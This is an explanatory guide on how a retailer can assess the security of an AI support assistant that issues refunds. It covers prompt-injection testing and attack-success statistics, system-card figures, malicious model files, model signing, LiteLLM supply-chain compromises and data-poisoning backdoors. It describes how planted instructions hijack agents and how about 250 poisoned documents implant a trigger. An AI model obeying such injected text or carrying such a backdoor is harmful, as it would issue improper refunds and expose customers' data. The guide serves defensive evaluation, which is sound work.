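Because no standard sets a maximum rate of successful attacks, the retailer has to judge for itself whether a model it did not build is safe enough to issue refunds. The retailer gets the best evidence by attacking its own assistant. The next best evidence is evaluations by outside bodies, and then the *system card*, the report a developer publishes on the tests it ran before releasing a model. The retailer can learn something about the *provider*, the company that runs the model for it, from certificates and questionnaires, but very little about how the model will react to an instruction in a delivery note.

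This order reflects how closely the tested system resembles the retailer's and who wanted a good result. The retailer's own test is the closest match, but the team that built the assistant usually wants to launch it, so someone else should run the test.

### Testing the assistant itself

ETSI requires operators to test before deployment but lets them design the test. The retailer could start by copying the assistant with the same model version, system prompt, search index and tools, and replacing the payment system with a dummy that records refunds without paying them. Testers then plant instructions wherever strangers can write, and send ordinary customer questions that should lead the assistant to fetch the planted text. They have to check the logs to confirm that it did, because the test doesn't show how the model handles an attack if the model never read it.

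Before they begin, the testers should define what counts as a successful attack, such as a refund on the wrong order or a reply containing another customer's address. Ordinary code can check for the refund in the dummy system's records. Using a second language model to judge the transcripts is riskier, because it reads the same planted instructions and could follow them. The test also needs plenty of legitimate requests, since an assistant that refused every request would get a perfect security score.

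Running the trials is cheap. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for the company's newest general-access model. A trial that uses 5,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens therefore costs six cents, and 3,000 trials cost $180. Paying testers to invent the attacks will cost far more.

This kind of test finds only the attacks the testers thought of. It is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, and it doesn't show which of the provider's employees can read customers' messages. It can also mislead a retailer choosing between models. If engineers spend a month refining attacks against their current model and then try them on a candidate, the candidate will probably look safer than it is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes this effect in public hacking competitions, where models the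 contestants targeted usually do worse on the resulting benchmark than models they never attacked. A fair comparison requires developing new attacks against each model.

### How many clean trials are enough

Even if testers run 300 attacks and none succeeds, the true success rate could be well above zero. If this rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance that all n attacks fail is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

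With 300 clean trials, the bound is 1%. A model that fails 1% of the time would still pass this test about one time in twenty. At that rate, ten of the 1,000 malicious items the retailer receives each month would get through. The testers would need 3,000 clean trials to lower the bound to 0.1%. If attacks succeed during testing, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7 for one success and 6.3 for two.

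All this assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 attacks are ten ideas in thirty wordings each, and the wordings of an idea always succeed or fail together, the testers have in effect run ten trials and the upper bound is about 26%. They would learn more from testing another twenty ideas than another thousand rewordings. Even then, the bound applies only to attacks similar to those tested, and a criminal may use a different kind.

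### Independent evaluations

An outside evaluator can run the same attacks against many models, which few operators have time to do. In the United States, the main government evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST and called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. In January 2025, its technical staff published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, where "agent hijacking" means indirect prompt injection against an agent.

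They used AgentDojo, an open-source test with simulated versions of an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack chat and a bank. Each scenario combines an ordinary task with a malicious instruction hidden in the data the agent will read. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The staff then worked with testers from the UK's AI Security Institute to write new attacks, using some of the workspace tasks for practice and holding back the rest. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on the held-back tasks.

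The staff also repeated each attack 25 times, because a model can respond differently to the same text. The average success rate rose from 57% for a single attempt to 80% when an attack counted as successful if any of the 25 attempts worked.

These figures are for a two-year-old model, so the retailer can't use them to choose a model today. But they are a good reason to distrust low success rates for well-known attacks, since the agent that resisted 89% of the best published attacks failed against most of the new ones.

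In September 2025, CAISI found that agents built on the most secure model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on the American frontier models it tested. CAISI has no model to sell, although its parent, the Department of Commerce, presented the results as a case for American AI. CAISI tested all the models itself, so the ratio means more than one calculated from two developers' reports. But the retailer can't use it to work out how often its own assistant would fail, because CAISI never saw the retailer's prompt, tools or refund rules.

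### Repeated attempts

A low attack success rate offers less protection than it seems to, because attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. An attacker can easily send 200 emails to a support address, and if each has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%.

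Real attempts are not independent, so the formula overestimates how often repeated attacks succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests by the security company Gray Swan in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. For the next model, Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a computer through its screen, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. The formula predicts practically 100% by then. The gap is probably because scenarios differ in difficulty, so attackers break the easy ones early and keep failing at the hard ones.

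An average of 0.5% shouldn't reassure the retailer much. It could arise because one task in 200 is defenceless and the other 199 are safe. An attacker who picks a task at random and tries it 200 times then has only a 0.5% chance of succeeding, but one who tries every task once will find the weak one and can use it as often as they like. If a sentence in a delivery note triggers one improper refund, the same sentence will probably work on the next order too, so the retailer should expect losses to come in bursts.

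Adaptive attackers also see how the assistant replied, change the wording and try again, so a later attempt can be much more likely to succeed than the first. In that case, the formula underestimates the risk if the operator uses the success rate of first attempts. However, Anthropic points out that every further attempt gives the operator another chance to notice the attack.

### Reading a system card

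The card for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, reports prompt-injection tests in several settings. In *computer use*, the model clicks and types on a screen, while in *tool use* it calls functions, as the retailer's assistant does. Anthropic ran most of the tests twice, with and without its safeguards against injection. The main safeguard is a set of detectors that inspect whatever a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the browser test, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

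| Setting | Scenarios | Attempts per scenario | Success without injection safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, tool use and computer use, with fixed attacks | 37 | 1 | 0.1% | Not reported |
| The same | 37 | 15 | 1.0% chance of at least one success | Not reported |
| Coding, older adaptive attacker | 40 | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 scenarios |
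| Coding, stronger adaptive attacker | 40 | 200 | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios |
| Computer use, adaptive attacker | 14 | 200 | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
| Browser, attacks written against an older model | 110 | 10 | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | None |

Gray Swan created the benchmark of fixed attacks with several developers, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute. It contains 1,804 attacks that people submitted to public competitions and that worked against several models. For tool use, the setting closest to the retailer's, the success rate after 15 attempts was 0.0%. However, Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, and it tried its adaptive attackers only on coding and computer use. The card therefore has no figure for the case that should worry the retailer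 most, an attacker who adapts to an assistant that calls functions.

The two coding results show how much the success rate depends on the attacker. The scenarios and the model were the same, but Gray Swan had trained the second attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded six times as often. The difference was even greater for Claude Sonnet 5, another of Anthropic's models. With its step-by-step reasoning turned off, 0.15% of the older attacker's attempts succeeded, compared with 40.30% of the stronger one's, so a buyer who saw only the first figure would have thought the model almost immune.

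Anthropic considers the stronger attacker unrealistic because it trains on the same scenarios used in the test and gets 200 attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know the target system and risks discovery with every attempt. This is a fair point, but it applies less well to a public support assistant, because anyone can open an account with the retailer, order a kettle and practise on the live system.

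In the browser test with safeguards, no attack succeeded in 110 scenarios. By the 3/n rule, the upper bound on the share of such scenarios that an attacker could break within ten attempts is therefore 2.7%. Counting all 1,100 attempts would lower the bound to 0.3%, but ten attempts at the same scenario aren't independent. In July, Claude Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios, as The Decoder reported, so the upper bound there is 2.3%. OpenAI writes of its own alignment tests, in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

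The retailer also needs to know which safeguards it would get. Anthropic tested the browser safeguards inside Claude Cowork, one of its products. A retailer that calls the model from its own software should rely on the results measured without safeguards unless the provider confirms in writing that the same safeguards apply.

Fable 5.1, the model named on the card, did not always produce the answers. When a request triggers one of Anthropic's filters for dangerous cyber security or biology requests, an older model may answer instead. In the first coding test, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response. In the second it answered about 64%, and every successful attack came through one of its responses. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The filters therefore seem to have made the system easier to hijack,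 although the requests that triggered them may also have contained the more effective attacks. Ordinary customer support messages will rarely trigger these filters, but an operator should still log which model answered each request.

### Why figures from different developers rarely compare

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives August 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol: about 0.05% of direct prompt-injection attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones succeeded. In October, OpenAI reported *robustness*, the share of attacks that fail. GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). Indirect attacks therefore succeeded 2.87% of the time, about a quarter less often than against GPT-5.6 Sol. The two rates are comparable only if OpenAI used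 the same attacks both times.

OpenAI's 2.87% is even harder to compare with Anthropic's results. It is much worse than Fable 5.1's 0.07% in computer use but much better than the same model's 56.87% in coding. OpenAI's direct attacks came from GPT-Red, a model it trained to find successful attacks, whereas Anthropic used Gray Swan's attackers and its own browser test. OpenAI's percentage is an average over attempts in its own test environments, while Gray Swan's benchmark measures whether an attacker succeeds at least once within a set number of attempts. The two companies may also have enabled different safeguards and defined a successful attack differently.

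A model's score can differ between versions of the same benchmark. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts was 2.0% in Anthropic's July card, The Decoder reported, and 4.8% in the September card. Between the two cards, the benchmark grew by nine scenarios and 670 attacks. A retailer that compared the July figure for Opus 5 with the September figure for a competitor would be comparing results from two different tests.

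The September card compares developers on a single version of the benchmark. After 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another developer, while most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gaps this large probably reflect real differences between the models. But Anthropic chose to publish the comparison, and it understands that Gray Swan tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards. The retailer could reasonably use these results to decide which two or three models to test, but not to predict how often its own assistant will fail.

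The newest or most capable model isn't always the most resistant to attacks. In the browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 0.28% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 2.64% of the time against Fable 5.1. In computer use the order was reversed, with 2.25% for Sonnet 5 and 0.07% for Fable 5.1.

### SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and AI-specific certificates

A provider's sales team will probably offer certificates and audit reports first, because they are ready to send. The most common is a SOC 2 report, which is an independent accounting firm's opinion rather than a certificate. The firm examines the provider's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The report always covers security, and the provider can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity.

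A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, typically three to twelve months, so it is much stronger evidence. For a Type 2 report, the auditor might take a sample of employees who left and check that the company removed their access on time. The retailer should request the full report rather than rely on the badge on the provider's website. The full report lists the systems the auditor examined, the controls that failed and the suppliers the audit excluded. It also lists the controls that customers must operate themselves, such as protecting their own access keys.

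A clean SOC 2 report is decent evidence that the provider manages its employees' access and its software changes with some discipline. But an auditor can issue that report, or certify the provider under ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, without testing the model against attacks such as malicious prompts.

Newer schemes cover the model's behaviour more directly. In 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, launched STAR for AI, which assesses providers against a catalogue of controls written for AI but still mostly examines processes. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents introduced the same year by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also requires regular technical tests in which assessors attack the agent. If the retailer buys a finished assistant from a vendor, it could learn more from a recent AIUC-1 test report than from SOC 2 reports. But the assessors will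 have tested the vendor's set-up without the documents, tools and refund policy that the retailer will add.

### What questionnaires can reveal

A security questionnaire is the weakest evidence, because the provider answers it about itself and knows which answers the customer wants. Providers will say yes to "Do you protect against prompt injection?" Questions that require a number or a document are more useful. The retailer could ask for the success rate in the provider's latest adaptive test, the number of attempts, the safeguards in use and the date. A failure to answer is also evidence about the provider's security.

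Only the provider can supply some facts, such as which subcontractors handle the prompts and whether its staff read flagged conversations. The retailer must largely trust the provider's answers, but it can attach them to the contract as formal statements, which gives the provider a reason to answer carefully.

### The intrusion at Anthropic

A model that resisted every injected instruction could still expose the retailer if intruders got into the provider's own systems. In October 2026, eSecurity Planet reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* that the security startup Cathedral had broken into Anthropic's systems. Cathedral said its AI agents entered through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages.

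Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. It said the intruders had not reached model weights, source code or conversations. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking its bug-bounty programme's rules. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

Both companies have an interest in their version of events, since a dramatic result would help the security startup and hurt the provider. They agree that outsiders got in, so the retailer can learn from the incident without settling the dispute. If Anthropic's account is right, its customers' conversations were safe, which is what a retailer would care about most. The contact details still matter, because a criminal who knows who manages the retailer's account can pose as the provider and ask that person for the secret key.

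Anthropic had announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2025. The intrusion shows how little a certificate guarantees, though Anthropic may still have deserved its own, since a well-governed company can be broken into through a supplier. The retailer would learn more by asking any provider which outside software can reach the provider's customer records and how quickly its own staff noticed the last intrusion.

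### Contract terms

A contract can give the retailer information and time, though it can't make a model resist attacks. The table lists the most important terms.

| Term | What to ask for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Data retention | How long the provider keeps prompts and answers, who can read them and whether it trains on them | Refund requests contain names, addresses and order histories |
| Notice of model changes | Advance warning of new versions and of changes to filters, substitute models and default settings | Any of these can change how often attacks succeed |
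| Version pinning | The right to stay on a fixed version for a stated period, with an overlap before it is retired | The retailer needs time to test the replacement |
| Incident notice | Notice within a fixed number of hours, covering the provider's suppliers too | The retailer may have to warn its own customers and replace its keys |
| Audit rights | Full audit reports, answers after a serious incident and written permission to attack its own assistant | Certificates leave gaps, and testing without permission may break the provider's terms |

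A court can override a provider's promise to delete data. In May 2025, a US court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep outputs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order didn't affect business customers with agreements under which OpenAI stored nothing. The retailer is therefore safer with a provider that never stores the text than with one that promises to delete it after 30 days, although it will then have to keep its own logs for investigations.

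The retailer can usually pin a version by requesting a dated model name instead of a general one that always points to the latest release. Pinning keeps the weights the same, but the provider may still be able to change the filters around them or the model that takes over when a filter triggers. The contract should specify which of these the provider can change without warning.

A small retailer won't be able to negotiate most of this with a large AI company, but it can compare the standard terms of several providers, including cloud companies that sell access to the same models on different conditions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives it some help with audits. If a provider processes personal data on the retailer's behalf, their contract must allow for audits and inspections, though providers often try to satisfy this with a SOC 2 report.

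### Retesting after each model update

Anthropic and OpenAI release models so often that a yearly test goes out of date within a few months unless the retailer pins a version. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, ten weeks after the card for Fable 5.1. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

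An update can make the assistant easier to attack even if the new model is better overall. Training changes many behaviours at once, so a model that has become better at following customers' instructions may also have become more likely to follow a stranger's. Settings also affect how often attacks succeed. In the computer-use test without safeguards, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.18% of the time with reasoning on and 3.57% with it off. Gray Swan, which specialises in testing models, had mislabelled some earlier results because Anthropic's newest models turned reasoning on when a tester left the setting blank. A retailer's engineers can make the same mistake, so they should record every setting with the result.

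The retailer can keep its old attacks and run them against each new version in the same set-up. The test has to be large enough to show a change in the success rate. If the rate doubles from 2% to 4%, 100 independent attacks would produce about two successes before the update and four after it, a difference that could easily be chance. With 1,000 attacks, the numbers would be about 20 and 40, which would rarely happen by chance. The testers should also write some new attacks for each version, because the developer may have trained the model on the old ones, or on similar ones, without making it resistant to anything else.

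It helps to decide in advance which result would block the update, because otherwise the people who want the new features will find reasons to accept any result. If the new version fails and the provider is about to retire the old one, the retailer can still move to the new version with refunds switched off.

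## Checking model files, training data and software packages

A retailer that rents its main model never handles that model's file, but it still downloads other models and software. The search step usually needs a small *embedding model*, which turns each document into a list of numbers so that the application can find passages with similar meanings. The retailer may also download a detector for malicious text, and its engineers will install hundreds of software packages. Any of these could contain code that steals the retailer's credentials. A downloaded model could also have a backdoor in its weights, which needs a separate check.

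### Model files that run code

Model weights are numbers, but many of the files that store them also contain instructions, usually because they use *pickle*, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a small program for rebuilding an object, and it can make Python call a named function with particular arguments. A legitimate file uses this to rebuild a table of weights, but an attacker's file can use it to run operating-system commands. These commands run while Python is loading the file, with all the privileges of the program that loaded it.

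PyTorch, the most popular software for building models, saves its files with pickle. Since early 2025, PyTorch has blocked calls to most functions named in a file by default, but engineers can turn this protection off, and some older models load only when it is off.

The SafeTensors format prevents this problem because it can't store instructions for a loader to execute. Each file contains a header listing the name, shape and position of every block of numbers, followed by the numbers. GGUF, a common format for running models on ordinary computers, also stores weights without code. The simplest rule for the retailer is to accept only such formats. If a model exists only as a pickle, an engineer can open it on an isolated machine with no credentials or network connection, save the weights as SafeTensors and then wipe the machine.

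This rule covers only the weights. Some models come with separate Python code, which the loading software runs if an engineer turns on an option to trust it. A malformed file could also exploit a bug in the loader, and a SafeTensors file can contain the weights of a backdoored model.

### What file scanners miss

Most scanners inspect a model file without loading it and look for functions on a blocklist. An attacker can often find an unlisted function that does the same thing as a listed one. *PickleBall* (2025) describes a test file that used Python's pathlib library to write to a location the attacker chose. ModelScan, a widely used scanner, missed it because its blocklist covered the usual functions for writing files but not those in pathlib.

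An attacker can sometimes get a malicious file past a scanner by renaming it. For *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), researchers uploaded one malicious pickle under several names to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The site's PickleScan tool flagged the file when its name ended in .pkl or .pt, but labelled it "not a pickle" when the name ended in .json or .keras.

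*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes ModelShield, a tool that loads and runs each model in isolation and records its requests to the operating system, such as opening a password file or connecting to an outside server. Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three sites in the spring of 2026 and found 41 malicious ones. All 41 were among the 105,000 models from Hugging Face, about one in 2,600 of them. They then compared ModelShield with four scanners that only read files.

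| Scanner | Caught, of 41 malicious models on Hugging Face | Caught, of 84 malicious files in an older test set | False alarms on 252 harmless files | Caught, of 29 disguised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 | 75 | 16 | 9 |
| PickleScan | 23 | 79 | 16 | 14 |
| Fickling | 33 | 2 | 252 | 18 |
| ModelAudit | 38 | 82 | 91 | 19 |
| ModelShield | 41 | 47 | 0 | 29 |

The first column of figures favors ModelShield because the 41 models are ones that ModelShield itself found. Ali and Case separately ran the other four scanners on 10,000 of the models. Together, those scanners flagged 565 models, but only eight were malicious, and ModelShield had caught five of the eight.

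ModelShield missed 37 files in the older test set, but 23 of them did only harmless things when run, such as printing a message. Others needed Windows or a missing software package, or contained broken code. These misses are therefore less alarming than they look. However, an attacker could write code that waits a week or runs only on a particular company's servers, and a tool that watches a model for a few seconds would miss it.

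ModelScan caught 89% of the malicious files in the older set but only 29% of those on Hugging Face, so a vendor's advertised detection rate is of little use to a retailer that doesn't know which files the vendor tested. Ali and Case recommend using both kinds of scanner. This adds little time, since ModelShield took a median of 12 seconds per model.

They classed only two of the 41 as real-world malware, so many of the others were probably tests or demonstrations. One of the two posed as a version of the Qwen2 language model and gave a remote attacker control of any computer that loaded it. People downloaded it 108 times in three days, while the site's own scanners did not flag it. The file was 10 kilobytes, but the weights should have taken up about 300 megabytes, so an engineer who looked at the file size would have noticed the problem.

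### Hashing and signing a model

A scanner looks for something bad inside a file. A hash or signature shows whether the file is the one that the developer published.

A *hash* is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, the most common method, produces 64 characters. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. ETSI's standard requires developers to publish hashes for this reason. But if the hash appears on the same web page as the download, an attacker who takes over the page can replace both.

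A digital signature solves this by linking the hash to a key that the attacker doesn't have. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard format for signing models. It works as follows:

1. The developer's program hashes every file in the model's folder, including the weights, the configuration and the *tokenizer*, which splits text into tokens.
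2. The program lists the files and their hashes in a *manifest*.
3. It signs the manifest with the developer's private key and stores the result in a separate signature file.
4. The retailer downloads the model and the signature file, hashes the model's files again and compares the results with the manifest.
5. The retailer's program uses the matching public key to check the signature, and confirms that the key belongs to the developer it expected.

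If someone alters the weights, step 4 fails. If they also rewrite the manifest to match, step 5 fails, because they can't sign the new manifest with the developer's key.

The developer can manage a private key or use a certificate from its company's own system. Either way, somebody has to protect a key for years, and Google (2023) notes that such secrets often leak. It suggests Sigstore, a free service that avoids long-lived keys. An engineer or a build system logs in to prove its identity, and Sigstore issues a certificate that is valid for only a few minutes. Sigstore also records the signing in a public log whose entries can't be changed or removed. According to Sigstore's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, developers who monitor the log can spot signatures they never made. Google (2025) recommends Sigstore as the default for models, partly because the log prevents an attacker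 from showing different versions to different users.

The last part of step 5 is easy to neglect. Anyone can create a key and sign a malicious model with it, so a program that accepts any valid signature gives almost no protection. The retailer has to store the signer identity it expects and have the program check that the model's signer matches it exactly.

Even then, the signature proves only that somebody using that identity signed these files and that nobody has changed them since, not that the model is safe. A developer that unknowingly trained a model on poisoned data will still sign it. An old version with a known flaw also keeps its valid signature, so the retailer must check that it has the version it meant to install. If the retailer adapts a model, it should sign the result itself and verify the signature each time a server loads the model, which would reveal tampering in its own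 storage.

### Two compromises of LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets an application use many companies' models through one interface. A retailer might install it to switch providers easily. The package handles the secret keys for all those providers, which makes it an attractive target for attackers.

In March 2026, attackers stole the credentials for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index from which most Python programmers download packages. The theft began with Trivy, an already compromised security scanner that LiteLLM used when building its software. On 24 March, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), version 1.82.7 had malicious code in the gateway program, and 1.82.8 added a file that Python reads whenever it starts, so the malware could run even if no program on the machine was using LiteLLM.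 The malware collected passwords, cloud credentials and the contents of environment variables, where many companies keep their model keys, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

FutureSearch (2026) noticed the malware when a bug in it overloaded and crashed one of the company's machines. Each time the malware ran, it started another Python process, which read the same file and started another. No employee had chosen to install LiteLLM. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* traces the installation to a tool server running inside the code editor Cursor. A tool server is a small program that gives a model access to outside tools. This one depended on LiteLLM without specifying a version, so it automatically downloaded the newest one.

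LiteLLM says the versions were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI runs the index and carried out the quarantine, so its figure is probably more reliable, and a company checking its records should use the longer period. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads in that time. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 downloads a minute, so PyPI estimates that 40–50% of all installations were fetching the newest version automatically.

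A *lock file* would have protected these users. It lists the exact version and hash of every package an application needs, including packages that other packages bring in, and the installer refuses anything else. LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made copy of the software, was not affected by the March attack because its dependencies were fixed. A list of version numbers alone is weaker, because an attacker with publishing rights could add a new file to an old version. Willison (2026) reported in July that PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, which reduces that risk.

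Lock files don't help on the day an engineer updates them, so PyPI also recommends a *cooldown*, a setting that makes the installer ignore any version less than, for example, three days old. This would have outlasted the two and a half hours in March. A victim discovered the malware that time, but security researchers also scan new packages without using them in their own software, so they could still find problems even if every user waited. A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, unless the retailer makes an exception for them, as some update tools do by default.

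LiteLLM tightened its release process after March, but attackers got in again in October. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) traces the attack to a configuration file that an engineer had published by mistake in May. LiteLLM's team removed the file but forgot to cancel one of the keys in it. On 10 October the attacker used that key to obtain an access token with full control over LiteLLM's code, and then stole tokens belonging to two engineers.

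LiteLLM's releases normally needed approval from a special account tied to a device in the company's office. That week, the company had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could trigger and approve a release. On 21 October the attacker pointed the release system at a lookalike code repository, "Berri-AI" instead of "BerriAI", then used one engineer's token to start the release and a second engineer's to approve it. The released version, 1.107.0, ran a credential stealer whenever Python started and could download further code, as reported in The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026).

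LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own release pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so verifying the signature would have falsely reassured customers. The cooldown would still have worked, because a researcher reported the package within half an hour and PyPI quarantined it about an hour and 45 minutes after publication. This time the container images weren't safe either. LiteLLM had to remove or redirect several image labels, including "latest", so companies that use containers should specify an image by its hash, not by a label that its publisher can move.

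In November, attackers published two malicious releases of Microsoft's Agent Framework that also ran when Python started, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026). A retailer that adopts a cooldown and lock files now doesn't need to predict which package attackers will compromise next.

### The AI bill of materials

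When news of such an attack breaks, the retailer must quickly find out whether it uses the package anywhere. A *software bill of materials* is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, and an *AI bill of materials* also lists the models and datasets. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026) advises companies that operate software, including AI software, to request such lists from their suppliers.

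The two main formats are CycloneDX, from OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Both can describe models and datasets as well as ordinary packages. The retailer can use either, as long as its scanning tools can read it.

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of what an AI bill of materials should contain at a minimum. The list has 50 fields in seven groups:

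- **Metadata** (10 fields): who made the list, when and with which tool.
- **System** (9): the components, how data flows between them and what the system is for.
- **Models** (13): each model's name, version, producer, hash, licence, training and known limitations.
- **Datasets** (10): where the data came from, how sensitive it is and its hash.
- **Infrastructure** (2): the software and hardware needed to run the system.
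- **Security** (4): controls, certifications, the producer's security contact and known vulnerabilities.
- **Performance indicators** (2): security test results and operating figures such as uptime.

The fields are voluntary, and the working group says that the list alone won't make a supply chain secure. The group also considered a field for how much autonomy a system has, but left it out because countries may handle autonomy differently. The retailer can add its own autonomy field to mark which of its systems can issue refunds.

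The table shows a few invented entries from the retailer's list on 23 March 2026, the day before the first LiteLLM attack. The package's version, identifier and hash are real.

| Field | Chat model | Embedding model | Gateway package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Rented chat model | Shop-search embedder | litellm |
| Producer | The model provider | An open-weight developer | BerriAI |
| Version | Dated version in the contract | 2.1 | 1.82.6 |
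| Identifier | Provider's model name | Download address and revision | pkg:pypi/litellm |
| SHA-256 hash | Unknown | 7c1e09… | 164a3e… |
| Role in the assistant | Writes replies and requests refunds | Finds policies and orders | Passes prompts to the chat model and holds its key |

The retailer doesn't know the chat model's hash because it never receives the model file. The G7 guidance tells companies to write "unknown" in such cases, which is more useful than a blank because it shows that someone checked.

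On 24 March the retailer would have needed to know whether the attack affected it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), the public advisory on the attack, gives the package identifier, pkg:pypi/litellm, and the affected versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. A program can compare these with every list the company keeps. It would find that the support assistant uses 1.82.6 and is safe. If it found 1.82.8 elsewhere, such as in a tool that summarises reviews for the marketing team, the retailer would know which machines to isolate and which keys to replace.

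The comparison can only find packages that are on the lists. It would miss a case like FutureSearch's if the lists left out packages that other packages bring in, or if they didn't cover employees' laptops, since the malware there came in through a code editor and not through a product. The lists also need to include versions that were installed earlier. If a build server installed 1.82.8 at noon and replaced it by evening, a list made the next morning wouldn't show it, although the malware had already taken the keys. LiteLLM published scripts that search old build logs for this reason. The retailer's list also doesn't show which packages its model provider uses, so the retailer would have to ask the provider.

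### Poisoned data and backdoors

A poisoned model can come in a safe format with a valid signature and a complete bill of materials, because the poisoning happens before the file is created. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish poisoning of the original training text from poisoning of the examples used to adapt a model. The retailer faces the first risk in models it downloads and the second in models it trains further.

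An attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents to poison a larger model as a smaller one, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Researchers had long assumed that the attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

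The backdoor didn't form reliably with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough in models of every size tested, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. An attacker who can publish web pages could plausibly get that many into a developer's training data.

The backdoor in this experiment was harmless and only made the model write gibberish. Teaching a model to approve refunds for one customer while behaving normally with everyone else is much harder, and the study doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough for that. It also doesn't cover the largest commercial models. But Souly and colleagues also tested the additional training that companies use to adapt finished models, and found that the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their percentage.

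A retailer that wants to train a model on its own chat transcripts should worry about this result in particular, because customers write half of every transcript. An attacker could open a few accounts and send 250 messages in a week. Spot checks probably wouldn't reveal them. If 250 of a million transcripts are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 has only a 22% chance of containing one. For a 95% chance, the retailer would have to read about 12,000, and the readers would still have to recognise a poisoned transcript.

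It is easier to limit how much any one person can contribute to the training data. The retailer can cap the number of transcripts per account, remove near-duplicates, and train the model to imitate only replies that its employees wrote or approved. It should also record the source of each example so that it can remove an attacker's contributions and retrain the model. A hash of the dataset helps only if the retailer computes it after these checks, because a hash can't reveal data that was already poisoned.

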